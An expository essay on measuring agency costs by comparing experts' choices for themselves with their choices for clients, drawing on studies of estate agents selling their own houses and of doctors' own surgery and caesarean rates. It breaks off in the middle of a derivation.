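# Measuring agency costs by comparing agents' own choices with their choices for clients

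## What the comparison measures

People often leave decisions to others. A homeowner lets an estate agent price a house, and a patient relies on a doctor's advice about whether to have an operation. Economists call the person who delegates the decision the principal, and the one who makes it or influences it through advice the agent. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the relationship as a contract in which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority. They were writing about company managers and shareholders, but they saw the same problem in universities, cooperatives and the real estate market. An AI system that negotiates or shops for someone is also in the agent's position.

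Jensen and Meckling open with a passage from Adam Smith, who in 1776 doubted that company directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. Researchers have since measured this contrast by comparing what experts do for themselves with what their clients end up with. They look, for example, at estate agents selling their own houses, or at doctors and pharmacists who need treatment themselves. Any difference they measure is the self-client gap. Part of the gap may be harm that agents do to their clients, but it has other possible causes, and some of them do clients no harm.

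### Agency cost and its three parts

Agency cost is what the principal loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best, plus what both spend to prevent this. Jensen and Meckling divide it into the principal's monitoring costs, the agent's bonding costs, and a residual loss.

Suppose a seller pays $400 for a second valuation to check the estate agent's figure. This is monitoring, a term Jensen and Meckling also apply to pay schemes, budget limits and operating rules. The agent spends $200 on a policy that would compensate a client he had wronged, which is bonding. The house still sells for $5,000 less than it would have if he had made every decision in the seller's interest, and this is the residual loss. The total agency cost is $5,600. Comparing the sale price with the prices agents get for their own houses might reveal the $5,000, but not the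 $600 spent on monitoring and bonding, which is not reflected in sale prices.

Spending on prevention matters more than the small sum suggests because it changes the loss that remains. Without the valuation, the seller might have lost $8,000. Jensen and Meckling define the residual loss as what is left after principal and agent have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worth their while. A small gap in some trade may therefore mean that its agents are faithful, or that its clients spend heavily on watching them, and nobody can tell which from the gap alone.

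*Agency Costs, Executive Compensation, Bonding and Monitoring* (2014) describes agency costs as "largely unquantifiable" and criticizes earlier studies for relying on proxies such as the make-up of a company's board. The residual loss is especially hard to measure because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a decision that nobody made. The agent's choices in their own dealings can stand in for that decision.

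### The agent's own choice as a standard

In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager owns a share α of a firm and can spend its money on things he enjoys at work, such as a bigger office or thicker carpets. A sole owner (α = 1) pays for every dollar of carpet himself, so he stops buying it when he would rather keep the next dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, a dollar of carpet costs him only 95 cents, so he buys somewhat more. The firm's market value drops from V\* under the sole owner to V′, and the difference, V\* − V′, is the residual loss. It is also the entire agency cost here, because Jensen and Meckling begin by ruling out monitoring and bonding.

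An estate agent on a 2 percent commission is roughly like a manager who owns 2 percent of the firm (α = 0.02). An extra $1,000 on the sale price earns him $20 if the house is a client's and $1,000 if it is his own. An evening of viewings that he would gladly do for his own house may therefore not be worth his while for a client's. Jensen and Meckling thought this loss of effort was probably a more serious conflict than managers' spending on perks such as carpets. Because an agent acting for himself bears the full result of his choices, researchers use those choices as the standard for what his clients should get.

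The sole owner is a slightly odd standard because he buys carpets too, so V\* is lower than the most the firm could be worth. His choice reflects his tastes as well as his full exposure to the costs, and a principal with other tastes might want something else. The size of the loss also doesn't show who bears it. In the model, outside investors foresee the extra carpets and offer less for the shares, so the manager who sells them bears the whole loss. Clients who expect a half-hearted effort from their agent could likewise negotiate a lower commission.

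In *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, Ang, Cole and Lin (2000) used the sole owner of agency theory as a baseline for measuring agency costs in 1,708 small American corporations. They assumed that firms whose manager held all the shares had zero agency cost, and compared the other firms with them. Agency costs were higher where an outsider ran the firm, and lower the more of it the manager owned. But the sole owners and the hired managers were different people running different businesses. Comparing estate agents' sales of their own property with their sales for clients is a tighter comparison, because both kinds of sale are handled by people in the same trade, and sometimes by the same person.

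### Five effects in one gap

Even then, several things differ at once. Take a mechanic who changes the tyres on his own car every 60,000 kilometres, while his customers, on his advice, change theirs every 45,000. The self-client gap is 15,000 kilometres, and one can write it as a sum:

gap = incentive effect + information effect + preference effect + role effect + selection effect

The incentive effect is the part of the gap between agents' own choices and their choices for clients that arises because the agent's pay differs from the principal's gain. A mechanic, for example, earns a margin on tyres he sells to customers but pays for his own.

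The information effect comes from experts knowing things that clients do not. A mechanic can tell from the tread that a tyre will last another winter. A customer without that knowledge will ask for new tyres to be safe, even at a garage that makes no profit on them.

The gap also includes a preference effect, which is the part that comes from experts and clients wanting different things. The mechanic, for example, may not mind a longer stopping distance in the wet, or may care more about the money.

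The role effect, which is less familiar, is the change in a person's choice that comes from deciding for someone else when pay, knowledge and tastes stay the same. The mechanic might tell his sister to change her tyres earlier than he changes his own because he would hate to be responsible for her accident, even though he earns nothing from her and she is as easy-going about risk as he is.

Finally, the agent's own case may differ from his clients' cases, which produces the selection effect. His car is light and is driven on motorways, while half his customers drive loaded vans.

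Only some of the difference between agents' own choices and their choices for clients is agency cost. The incentive effect is an agency cost wherever it leaves the customer worse off. The role effect can be one too, if excessive caution costs the sister money without adding any safety she would have paid for. The information effect is a real loss to the customer, but it counts as agency cost only to the extent that the mechanic could have fixed it by speaking frankly and did not. Preference and selection effects are not a loss to anyone, as with the vans that did need new tyres.

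Any of the five can also be negative. If the mechanic drove a heavy old truck on bad roads, his own tyres would wear out sooner, and this could cancel an incentive effect of the same size. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the service is good.

There is a further difficulty with the sum, which is that the effects do not simply add. A model by Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, makes this easy to see. An obstetrician earns π more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. Consider a patient whose medical need falls short of the level that would justify surgery by a distance d. If she knows this, she will refuse the operation, and advising it costs the doctor g(d) in her esteem, an amount that grows with d. Advising against it earns him g(d). If she does not know, she does whatever he recommends and has no view of his advice. He cannot tell which kind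 of patient she is, and he puts the chance that she is informed at q. Recommending surgery is then worth (1 − q)π − q·g(d) to him, and advising against it is worth q·g(d). He recommends the needless operation when

(1 − q)π > 2q·g(d)

The condition fails for every such patient if π is zero, and also if π is unchanged and q is one. Either removing the fee difference or informing every patient would therefore eliminate all of the needless surgery, so one could attribute all of it to either pay or ignorance. The five-effect sum therefore needs a stated order, such as equalising pay first, then knowledge, then the rest, and crediting each effect with the change at its own step. A different order will give a different split of the same gap.

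### Four designs

Researchers often treat rather different studies as one method. Johnson and Rehavi group together studies of the treatment doctors choose for themselves, studies of the treatment doctors say they would choose, and Levitt and Syverson's (2008) study of house sales, *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, describe their work on shoppers as close in spirit to both Johnson and Rehavi's paper and Levitt and Syverson's. All of these studies use experts as the benchmark, but they differ in which effects can contribute to the gap each one measures.

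| Design | Incentive | Information | Preference | Role | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent transacts for himself and for clients (estate agents, advisers) | Yes | Only through what the client cannot check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The expert is another expert's client (doctors as patients) | Same fee for both; it matters where the patient cannot judge | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| The expert shops with no client involved (pharmacists) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
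| The expert states what he would choose, and what he would advise, in the same imagined case (surveys) | No fee at stake | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An estate agent knows as much about local house values when he sells a client's house as when he sells his own, so his knowledge cannot by itself produce a gap between the two. The client's lack of that knowledge is what matters. Levitt and Syverson start from the agent's incentive to talk clients into selling too cheaply and too quickly, and he can persuade only clients who cannot check whether a better offer was likely to come. This design is the closest to the idea of agency cost, and the only one in which all five effects can be present together.

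Studying doctors as patients involves a different comparison. Johnson and Rehavi compare physicians giving birth with other women giving birth, although they introduce their study by asking whether physician-mothers choose the same treatment for themselves as for their patients. The physician-mothers come from many specialties, and other doctors treat the women they are compared with, so no one in the data makes the same decision once for herself and once for a client. The obstetrician's fee for a given operation is the same whoever the patient is, but his advantage in knowledge is smaller when the patient is a doctor. As the American Economic Association explains in its summary of the study, researchers who look at treatment records afterwards struggle to tell which procedures a patient needed. Johnson and Rehavi would ideally compare each patient's care with what her doctor believes she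 would ask for if perfectly informed. The closest substitute they can observe for that perfectly informed patient is a physician-patient, who may still differ in how she values her time, in her attitude to risk (both preference effects), or in which hospital she picks (selection). A doctor may also worry more, or less, about a lawsuit from a colleague, which would make the incentives not quite equal even though the fees are the same.

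A pharmacist buying aspirin for herself is not acting as an agent. Bronnenberg and colleagues compare pharmacists with other shoppers, all spending their own money, so the gap contains no incentive or role effect as defined above and does not measure an agency cost. It can help show how much a lack of knowledge costs people, if "knowledge" includes the skill of turning facts into good decisions as well as the facts themselves, as "information" does in their paper. Selection can still affect the gap, for example if pharmacists get discounts or free samples at work.

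A survey can present the same case for both choices. If a researcher asks a doctor which treatment she would choose for herself and which she would recommend to a patient with the same illness, her knowledge and the severity of the illness are the same for both answers. Her answers can still differ because she imagines that the patient wants something else, or because she is deciding for another person. The drawback is that her answers usually have no real consequences. And if the researcher compares her stated choice with the care that real patients received, the difference again reflects all five effects, as well as the unreliability of hypothetical answers.

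### Two assumptions

Whichever design they use, researchers who treat an expert's choice as the standard assume that the expert chooses well and that the same choice would suit the client. Bronnenberg and colleagues are unusually explicit about both assumptions. In their model, a national brand costs Δp more than the shop's own brand. A shopper believes the national brand is worth Δv more to him, while its true extra value to him is Δṽ. He buys it if Δv is at least Δp, but with accurate beliefs he would buy it only if Δṽ were at least Δp. For example, if the brand costs $4 more and he thinks it is worth $5 more, but it is really worth $1 more, he buys it and is $3 worse off than with the shop's brand.

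Nobody can observe Δṽ, so Bronnenberg and colleagues infer it from what experts buy. This works only if the experts' beliefs are accurate and the true benefit is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers.

Experts can be wrong about their own affairs. A financial adviser who believes in an expensive fund will put his own savings into it along with his clients', and there will be no gap to measure however much they all lose. None of the four designs can detect mistakes that experts make both for themselves and for their clients. Mistakes that experts make only for themselves do produce a gap, but it isn't an agency cost. For example, a doctor who neglects her own health makes her patients look overtreated.

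The assumption that the expert's own choice would suit the client can fail even when the expert has made no mistake. In an example from Bronnenberg and colleagues, believing in a branded painkiller might make it relieve a headache better. The pharmacist would then be right to buy the cheaper one, and a customer who trusts the brand may be right to buy the brand. The assumption is generally stronger the more a decision depends on taste. It is very strong when the decision is how to spend the last months of a life, and fairly weak for a house sale, because nearly every seller would like a higher price, though sellers differ in how long they can wait for one.

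## Estate agents selling their own houses

In the United States, a home seller typically pays a commission of 6 percent of the price, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent split evenly. Each agent gives about half of his share to his firm, so the seller's agent keeps about 1.5 percent of any increase in the price, compared with nearly all of it when he sells his own house.

Suppose a $300,000 house would fetch 3.7 percent more, or $11,100, if the owner waited another week. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a study by Levitt and Syverson, the owner would get $10,434 of the increase after commission and her agent about $167. The agent would have to put in another week of viewings, phone calls and advertising to earn that $167. If that week costs him $200, as Levitt and Syverson suppose,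 the price would have to rise by $13,333 for him to break even, so he does better by advising his client to take the offer she already has.

A client may follow her agent's advice even if she knows it is slanted. In Levitt and Syverson's model, the advice is still useful to a client who cannot judge offers herself, because the agent would tell her to refuse a really bad one. The model predicts that agents' own houses will sell for more and take longer to sell than their clients' houses, and that both differences will be larger where the agent knows much more than the client.

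### The Chicago sales

Levitt and Syverson tested these predictions on 98,038 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002. Their records came from the multiple listing service, the database where local agents share their listings. Each record shows whether the agent had an ownership interest in the house, which was the case in 3,330 sales.

Before any adjustment, the agents' houses sold for about 12 percent more than others on the same block. But agents also tended to live in larger and newer houses, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms. To compare like with like, Levitt and Syverson estimated the equation

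y = γ·A + β·X + κ + λ + ε

Here y is either the logarithm of the sale price or the number of days on the market. A is 1 if the agent owned the house and 0 if a client did, and X stands for the recorded features of the house. The term κ allows each city its own price level in each year, λ does the same for each city block, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient γ is then the gap between an agent's house and a client's house with the same recorded features on the same block. It shrank as they added controls:

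| Controls | Extra price for agents' own houses | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| City and year, number of rooms, size of garage | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| Also age, style, building material, air conditioning and the agent's number of sales | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| Also selected words in the listing, such as "granite" or "as-is" | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| Also the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |

The last row gives the most commonly quoted figures, which are the same in the 2005 working paper and the 2008 Levitt and Syverson article. For the median house in the sample, which sold for $208,000, the premium is about $7,700.

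### What the extra days cost

A seller who waits has her money tied up for longer. Levitt and Syverson assume this costs her 20 percent a year, a rate they call extremely high. Over 9.5 days, that is about 0.5 percent of the price, which leaves a net gap of 3.2 percent. On the $300,000 house, the wait costs about $1,560. Subtracting this from the $10,434 the owner would have kept leaves a loss of nearly $8,900 from selling early.

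The agent gains very little from selling a client's house sooner and for less. If his work on the sale is valued at $200 a week, he saves about $270 of work and gives up $167 in commission, so he is roughly $100 better off. Most of the client's loss goes to the buyer, who pays less for the house, so a bad incentive can evidently cost a client far more than it earns the agent.

The 9.5 days may understate the extra wait, because they cover only houses that sold, and agents' own listings were slightly more likely to end without a sale. When Levitt and Syverson also counted the days that unsold houses spent on the market, agents' houses took 135 days per sale and clients' houses took 111. They did not adjust this comparison for the larger size of agents' houses. But even 24 extra days would cost only 1.3 percent at the same rate, well below the 3.7 percent premium.

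### Blocks where the houses differ

An owner can learn what her house is worth from the prices her neighbours got if the houses on her street are identical, but she depends more on her agent if they are all different. Levitt and Syverson sorted the houses into 21 styles, such as ranch and colonial. For each block, they squared each style's share of the houses and added up the results. A block of only ranch houses scores 1, and one that is half ranch and half colonial scores 0.5.

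They then split the blocks into three equal groups by how much house styles varied. The premium on agents' own houses was 4.3 percent where styles were most mixed, 3.9 percent in the middle group, and 2.3 percent where houses were most alike. Agents' own houses stayed on the market 9.5, 11.9 and 5.1 days longer, respectively, though the last figure is not statistically different from zero. The premium also fell over time, from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 percent in 2000–2002, as the internet made sale prices easier to look up.

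Levitt and Syverson take these patterns as strong support for their explanation, but the block test is less decisive because its result could have other causes. Where houses on a block differ in style, they probably also differ more in condition and finish, which the records capture badly. If agents own the better-kept houses, their premium will be larger on mixed blocks regardless of what their clients know. Offers probably also vary more on these blocks, so waiting for a better one would raise the sale price more.

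### Houses and condominiums in Texas

A second team found a similar premium at about the same time. In *Conflicts between principals and agents*, Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) studied house sales in Texas between 1998 and 2002. They reported that agents got about 4.5 percent more for their own houses but sold them no faster than their clients' houses. In *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (2007), they found a similar premium for flats in the same area, but the agents' own flats took longer to sell.

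Other economists have mixed up the two papers. In *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, Bernheim and Meer (2008) quote a premium of 3.0–7.0 percent from the 2005 paper. The sentence they quote almost certainly comes from the 2007 paper and is about condominiums, whereas the 4.5 percent premium is for houses.

Levitt and Syverson rely heavily on the difference in waiting times. They argue that if agents simply worked harder on their own sales, or owned nicer houses, their houses should sell faster as well as for more. Only bad advice to clients would explain a higher price together with a longer wait. In the Texas sales, agents' own houses did not take longer to sell, so hard work or nicer houses would explain the premium just as well.

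### Patience and bargaining skill

Agents may find it easier than their clients to wait for a higher price. A client who has already bought her next house may prefer $300,000 now to $311,100 later, and an agent who gets her a quick sale has served her well. In the five-effect sum, this would be a preference effect and no loss to anyone.

Levitt and Syverson answer that a client would have to be absurdly impatient, discounting the future at 140 percent a year, to turn down an extra 3.7 percent for a wait of 9.5 days. This seems right if the better offer is certain. But a seller who refuses an offer may not get another as good, so a nervous one might accept it without being anywhere near that impatient. Levitt and Syverson see no reason for agents to be less nervous than their clients, since a fall in house prices hurts both an agent's income and the value of his home.

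The type of client seems to matter more than Levitt and Syverson allowed. *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, a later study of sales in Indiana, reports that mainly institutional clients' houses sold for less, and faster, than agents' own. An institution that owns an empty house may well want a quick sale, and there is no obvious reason it would be easier to fool than a family. However, when Levitt and Syverson repeated their analysis without the 15,232 houses whose listings had words like "foreclosure" or "as-is", the premium on agents' own houses barely changed, at 3.6 percent. That would have removed many repossessed houses, though not every sale by an institution.

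Bargaining skill is a weaker alternative explanation for the higher prices agents get for their own houses. An agent also negotiates for his clients, so his skill should raise their prices too, unless he uses less of it for them. Levitt and Syverson checked this by comparing each agent's own house with the houses the same agent sold for clients. The premium fell to 2.9 percent and the extra wait to 6.5 days, so differences between agents explain some of the gap but not most of it.

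They also looked at sales in which the buyer had no agent and so ought to have been easier to bargain with. Agents got 1.9 percent more from these buyers when selling their own houses, but practically nothing more when selling a client's. The seller's agent collects both halves of the commission if the buyer has no agent, so he has good reason not to risk a client's deal by pushing for a higher price. Skill alone can't easily explain this result, and I don't see how impatient clients would produce it either.

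### Better houses

Agents may have better taste, look after their homes better, or repaint before a sale, and the usual records would include none of this. Levitt and Syverson tried to estimate how much these differences could matter. Their estimate of the premium on agents' own houses fell from 4.2 to 3.7 percent as their controls explained more of the variation in prices. If that trend continued until the controls explained all of it, the premium would be 3.4 percent. This assumes that the unrecorded features of a house are related to agent ownership in the same way as the recorded ones.

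Their argument that nicer houses should sell faster also fits poorly with some of their own estimates. Houses with "granite" in the listing sold for about 9 percent more but took 12 days longer, although "stunning" houses sold 8 days faster. A higher price and a longer wait are therefore not a reliable sign of bad advice.

Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the remarks in agents' listings to account directly for the hidden features. In their example from Phoenix, two houses with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and nearly the same floor area sold within two weeks of each other in the same neighbourhood, one for $124,000 and the other for $88,000. The more expensive one had a custom kitchen and a beautiful pool, according to its listing, while the other needed cosmetic repairs and pool replastering. A standard price equation misses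 both prices by roughly 15 percent, in opposite directions. Adding the listing remarks to the equation reduces the errors to about 1 and 4 percent.

Levitt and Syverson had used words too, but they chose about 60 of them by hand. Liu and colleagues started with the 2,000 most frequent words in each city and let a statistical procedure choose. The procedure, called LASSO, is a regression that minimises

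(sum of squared errors) + λ·(sum of the absolute sizes of the word coefficients)

The penalty λ sets the coefficients of unhelpful words to zero. One regression with this penalty selected the words that predict a house's price, and a second selected the words that predict that an agent owns it. The final price equation included every word selected by either regression.

The second list is needed because the small effects of omitted words add up. Suppose "new carpet" adds 1 percent to a price, too little for the first run to detect, but appears in 30 percent of agents' own listings and 10 percent of their clients'. Leaving it out would inflate the premium by 0.2 points, and leaving out ten such phrases would inflate it by 2. In Atlanta, 383 words predicted price and 224 predicted agent ownership, but only 21 were on both lists. Many of the words typical of agents' own houses described cheap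 improvements such as fresh paint or new appliances.

The premium shrank by more than half in both cities. Across 105,223 Atlanta sales from 2007 to 2016, it fell from 3.3 to 1.5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Across 274,824 Phoenix sales from 2000 to 2013, it fell from 4.1 to 1.7 percent and remained significant. With Levitt and Syverson's word list, the Phoenix premium had fallen only to 3.2 percent. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the remarks among the houses at random, the premium went back up, so the drop was not just a result of adding hundreds of variables.

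Comparing successive sales of the same house controls for its permanent features. In Phoenix, this comparison put the premium on agents' own houses at 2.9 percent without controls for the listing's wording and 1.3 percent with them. Those controls are still needed because an owner can change the house between sales, for example by repainting it.

Two of their other results count against the Chicago explanation. Agents' own houses generally did not stay on the market longer, except in Phoenix during the housing bust. The Phoenix premium also grew from 0.9 percent in 2000–2003 to 2.6 percent after the bust, even with the words included, though it should have shrunk if the internet had been eroding agents' advantage.

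### How much of the premium is left

The 2018 draft concludes that "an agency problem does not exist", and the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) says that the premiums "dissipate" once the text is included. The draft's figures don't fully support either statement. The Phoenix premium of 1.7 percent is more than five times its standard error. The Atlanta estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or the original 3.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 3.5 percent.

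Some of the price difference that disappears after controlling for the words in listings may also be agency cost. If an agent repaints his own house because it is profitable, but doesn't bother to suggest it to a client, the client loses the profit she would have made. A $2,000 paint job that adds $3,000 to the price would have left her $1,000 better off. Controlling for the paint as a feature of the house leaves out that $1,000 loss, while ignoring the paint overstates the loss as $3,000.

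Agents write the listing remarks themselves, so the remarks are not a neutral record of quality. Liu and colleagues found that agents in Phoenix wrote about as much for clients' houses as for their own, but *Why Disclose Less Information?* reports that agents generally disclose less in listings when the house is theirs. If they leave out good features, the premium that remains after adjusting for the remarks still includes some hidden quality. If they leave out defects, their houses look better on paper than they are, and the adjustment removes too much of the premium.

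*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, a later study with details of both brokers and sellers, finds nearly the same premium. Sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6 percent, or $3,200, more than other sellers. Spouses, siblings and parents of licence holders got a similar premium. The gap was larger where agents had training in valuation and smaller where public records were informative, much as Levitt and Syverson would expect. The relatives' premium is hard to explain by the agents' own skill or patience alone, though relatives may also get free advice on what to fix before selling.

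A premium of 1.5 to 2 percent is therefore a better estimate than 3.7 percent. At 1.6 percent, the owner of a $300,000 house receives $4,800 less, or about $4,500 less after commission. If getting the higher price would have meant waiting the extra 9.5 days, her net loss is about $3,000, a third of the original figure. Poor incentives probably account for part of this, but none of these studies can measure how much.

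A client might still do better with such an agent than with none. Bernheim and Meer tested this using 755 sales of homes on Stanford University land, 133 of them through brokers. The university lists every home free of charge, so sellers don't need a broker to reach buyers. They compared sales of the same homes and found that using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 to 7.7 percent, with no evidence that sellers' preferences or negotiating skills were the reason.

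The effect at Stanford is puzzlingly large. A broker's expertise should offset some of the harm from his incentives, so the agency cost there would have to be even higher than 5.9 percent, well above the premium that agents got for their own houses in Chicago. Only the university's faculty and some senior staff can own these homes, and brokers may be less useful in such a small market. Agents may also not be very good at selling their own houses, in which case comparing them with their clients would understate what clients lose.

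## Doctors' own operations and births

A home seller can check her estate agent's advice against what her neighbours' houses sold for, but a woman whose obstetrician recommends surgery several hours into labour has no similar check and no time for a second opinion. Health economists suspect that doctors sometimes use this advantage to sell care that pays them better. They call this supplier-induced demand, which is care that a patient accepts on her doctor's advice but would refuse if she knew as much as the doctor. They generally trace the idea to *Supplier-Induced Demand* by Evans (1974).

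### What counts as induced demand

Some wasteful care falls outside this definition. Pauly (1979), in *What Is Unnecessary Surgery?*, uses the example of removing a child's tonsils and adenoids. On his rough figures, the operation saves 22 days of illness over five years, worth $25 each to the parents, and 4.3 doctor visits, worth $30 each, for a total benefit of $679. The hospital and doctors charge about $390, and a small added risk of death counts for another $20 to $60, so the operation is worth having.

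But insurance pays most of the bill, and the family's share is only $59 to $99. Suppose another child is rarely ill and would gain only $200 from the operation, which costs at least $410. His parents would still agree to it even if they were fully informed, and a doctor who recommends it is acting faithfully for the family. *The Availability Effect* reserves the term "demand creation" for cases where a truly informed patient would have refused and the doctor manipulated the information to get her approval. Doctors' choices for themselves are therefore a guide to what informed, insured patients want, which may include care that is worth less than it costs.

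The definition in *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson 2014), a review of the evidence, also requires that the doctor go against his own view of the patient's interests. A surgeon who sincerely overrates an operation does not induce demand under this definition.

### Why compare doctors with other patients?

Economists first looked for induced demand by checking whether places with more surgeons had more surgery. As Johnson recounts, Fuchs reported in 1978 that 10 percent more surgeons led to 3 percent more operations. But Dranove and Wehner later used a similar method and found that more obstetricians led to more births. Obstetricians' advice is unlikely to cause births, so this result casts doubt on the method. Green, in *Physician Induced Demand for Medical Care*, ran another early test and could not reject the hypothesis that doctors induce no demand.

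Other researchers have found that doctors respond to changes in fees, but this alone doesn't show that they mislead patients. A doctor with perfectly informed patients might also prefer the work that pays best, and offer each patient one treatment to take or leave. But a doctor who did only this would have no reason to treat informed and uninformed patients differently, so Johnson considers a comparison between the two more telling.

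A doctor who falls ill is an informed patient, and the colleague who treats her still earns his usual fee. If fees reward surgery and doctors persuade patients to have it, doctors should have fewer operations than other people.

### Surveys in California and Ticino

For the first study, *The Physician-Patient as an Informed Consumer of Surgical Services* (1974), Bunker and Brown asked doctors, lawyers, Protestant ministers and businessmen in Santa Clara and some other Californian counties which operations they had ever had. Doctors' families had had at least as many operations as the other professional families in the same county. All of these groups had 25 to 30 percent more surgery than the American population as a whole. Bunker and Brown concluded that demand for surgery would rise as the public became better informed.

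Hay and Leahy (1982), in *Physician-induced demand*, took the same approach with survey data that let them adjust for income, insurance and self-reported health. They too found that doctors used more care than other people.

In Switzerland, Domenighetti, Casabianca and colleagues (1993) found the opposite in *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services*. In 1987 they posted questionnaires to doctors, lawyers and a sample of the general population in Ticino, the country's Italian-speaking canton. They asked about seven operations that made up about a quarter of all surgery there. Between 82 and 95 percent of each group replied. The table shows the share of people who had ever had each operation, adjusted for age and sex. The tonsil and appendix figures are for respondents' children.

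| Operation | Doctors | Lawyers | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of tonsils | 21.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| Removal of appendix | 13.3% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Dilatation and curettage (scraping of the womb) | 33.7% | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| Removal of womb | 10.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Hernia repair | 4.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Removal of haemorrhoids | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Removal of gallbladder | 2.7% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

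Across all seven operations, the general population had had about a third more surgery than doctors. Appendectomy was the only one the general population had not had more often. It is also probably the operation where doctors have the least room to persuade patients, since appendicitis is usually an emergency.

Domenighetti and colleagues think the Californian result came from financial barriers. Health insurance had covered practically everyone in Switzerland for decades, whereas many Americans could not afford an operation. If poorer people go without hernia repairs, doctors will seem to have a lot of surgery even if they refuse every operation they don't need. Bunker and Brown also had to estimate the general population's operations from one period's hospital discharges, which is unreliable if surgery rates have changed over people's lifetimes.

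These are good reasons to distrust the comparison with the whole country, but they do not explain why Californian doctors had at least as much surgery as lawyers and businessmen in the same county, who answered the same questionnaire and could presumably pay. Johnson notes that prices, quality of care and health may all differ between professions. For instance, if colleagues charged doctors less, doctors could have had enough extra operations to outweigh any that their knowledge helped them avoid.

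Ticino had too few women doctors for the Swiss study, so Domenighetti and colleagues added women doctors from eight other cantons, but they drew the general population sample only from Ticino. Some of the difference in women's operations may therefore be a difference between cantons. This matters for gallbladder operations, because the whole gap there came from women (2.0 percent of women doctors against 6.5 percent of other women). Differences between cantons can't explain the gap in tonsil operations, because all the doctors' children lived in Ticino.

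The lawyers had only 5 percent more surgery than doctors, a difference that could easily be chance, even though they had no medical training. Income and education don't explain this, since a group of managers and other professionals had 25 percent more surgery than doctors. Domenighetti and colleagues suggest that surgeons are careful with lawyers because lawyers can sue. If so, surgeons may be careful with doctors for a similar reason, and doctors' medical knowledge would explain less of their low rates.

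### Births in California and Texas

Johnson and Rehavi chose childbirth because it avoids some of these difficulties. Doctors can't persuade a woman to be pregnant, so they can influence only how she gives birth. All American doctors learn some obstetrics in training, and a woman in labour is conscious and can object. Obstetricians also have a clear financial reason to prefer caesareans. Medicare, the public insurance programme, pays them $2,295 on average for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal birth, and a caesarean usually takes them less time.

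They matched the names on Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. To keep the comparison fair, they used only first births of single babies, to mothers aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a college degree. This left 582,528 births, 3,286 of them to doctors. They compared the two groups after adjusting for age, race, local income, the baby's size and many medical risks.

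Outside hospitals owned by insurers, 29.1 percent of mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean. The adjusted rate for doctors was 2.1 percentage points, or 7 percent, lower. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to have a scheduled caesarean. The whole difference came from women who had gone into labour intending to give birth vaginally, and whose obstetrician then had to decide whether to operate. Medical guidelines for that decision are often vague, so obstetricians have the most room there to follow their own interests.

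The gap may arise because doctors pick better hospitals. When Johnson and Rehavi compared women within the same hospital, it shrank from 2.1 to 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of hospital explains about a fifth of it. In Texas, doctors had 8.5 percent fewer caesareans than comparable mothers, and the choice of hospital explained a quarter of the gap. Some Texas records also name the obstetrician. Among patients of the same obstetrician, the gap was 2.5 points instead of 3.1, though this estimate comes from fewer births and is only marginally significant. In their abstract, Johnson and Rehavi round these results, saying that doctors are "approximately 10 percent less likely" to have a caesarean and that a quarter of the effect is due to such choices.

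In the Texan records, Johnson and Rehavi could also identify most doctors' specialties. Surgeons, anaesthetists and doctors who care for mothers or babies had a caesarean rate about 4.1 percentage points lower than that of mothers who were not doctors. For doctors in specialties with little bearing on childbirth, the difference was only about 1 point. Nurses, who know more than most patients but less than doctors, also had a rate about 1 point lower.

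### What changes in an HMO hospital

About 15 percent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that also runs hospitals and employs doctors. This HMO paid 95 percent of its doctors a salary, and medical groups that stayed under budget could earn extra. The HMO also bore the cost of each operation. A caesarean therefore lost the hospital money and brought the obstetrician no financial gain.

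In Johnson and Rehavi's model, this means that π, the obstetrician's extra profit from a caesarean, is negative. He now has a reason to advise against an operation that the patient needs, and he does so when

(1 − q)·|π| > 2q·g(d)

where q is again the chance that she is informed, d is how far her need exceeds the level that justifies surgery, and g(d) is what bad advice costs him in her esteem. Uninformed mothers should now have too few caesareans instead of too many. Informed mothers should have the right number in both kinds of hospital, so doctors should have fewer caesareans than other mothers outside the HMO and more inside it.

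The table shows Johnson and Rehavi's results as percentage-point differences in caesarean rates relative to mothers outside the HMO who were not doctors, after the same adjustments as before.

| | Outside HMO-owned hospitals | Inside HMO-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Other mothers | 0 | −4.94 |
| Doctors | −2.04 | −1.45 |
| Gap (doctors minus others) | −2.04 | +3.49 |

The contrast helps to separate the effect of pay from taste. Suppose doctors differ from other informed women in how much they like the idea of surgery, and that this changes their caesarean rate by t points wherever they give birth. Let o be the points of needless surgery among other mothers outside the HMO, and u the points of needed surgery that other mothers inside it miss. If doctors escape both problems, then

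gap outside = t − o

gap inside = t + u

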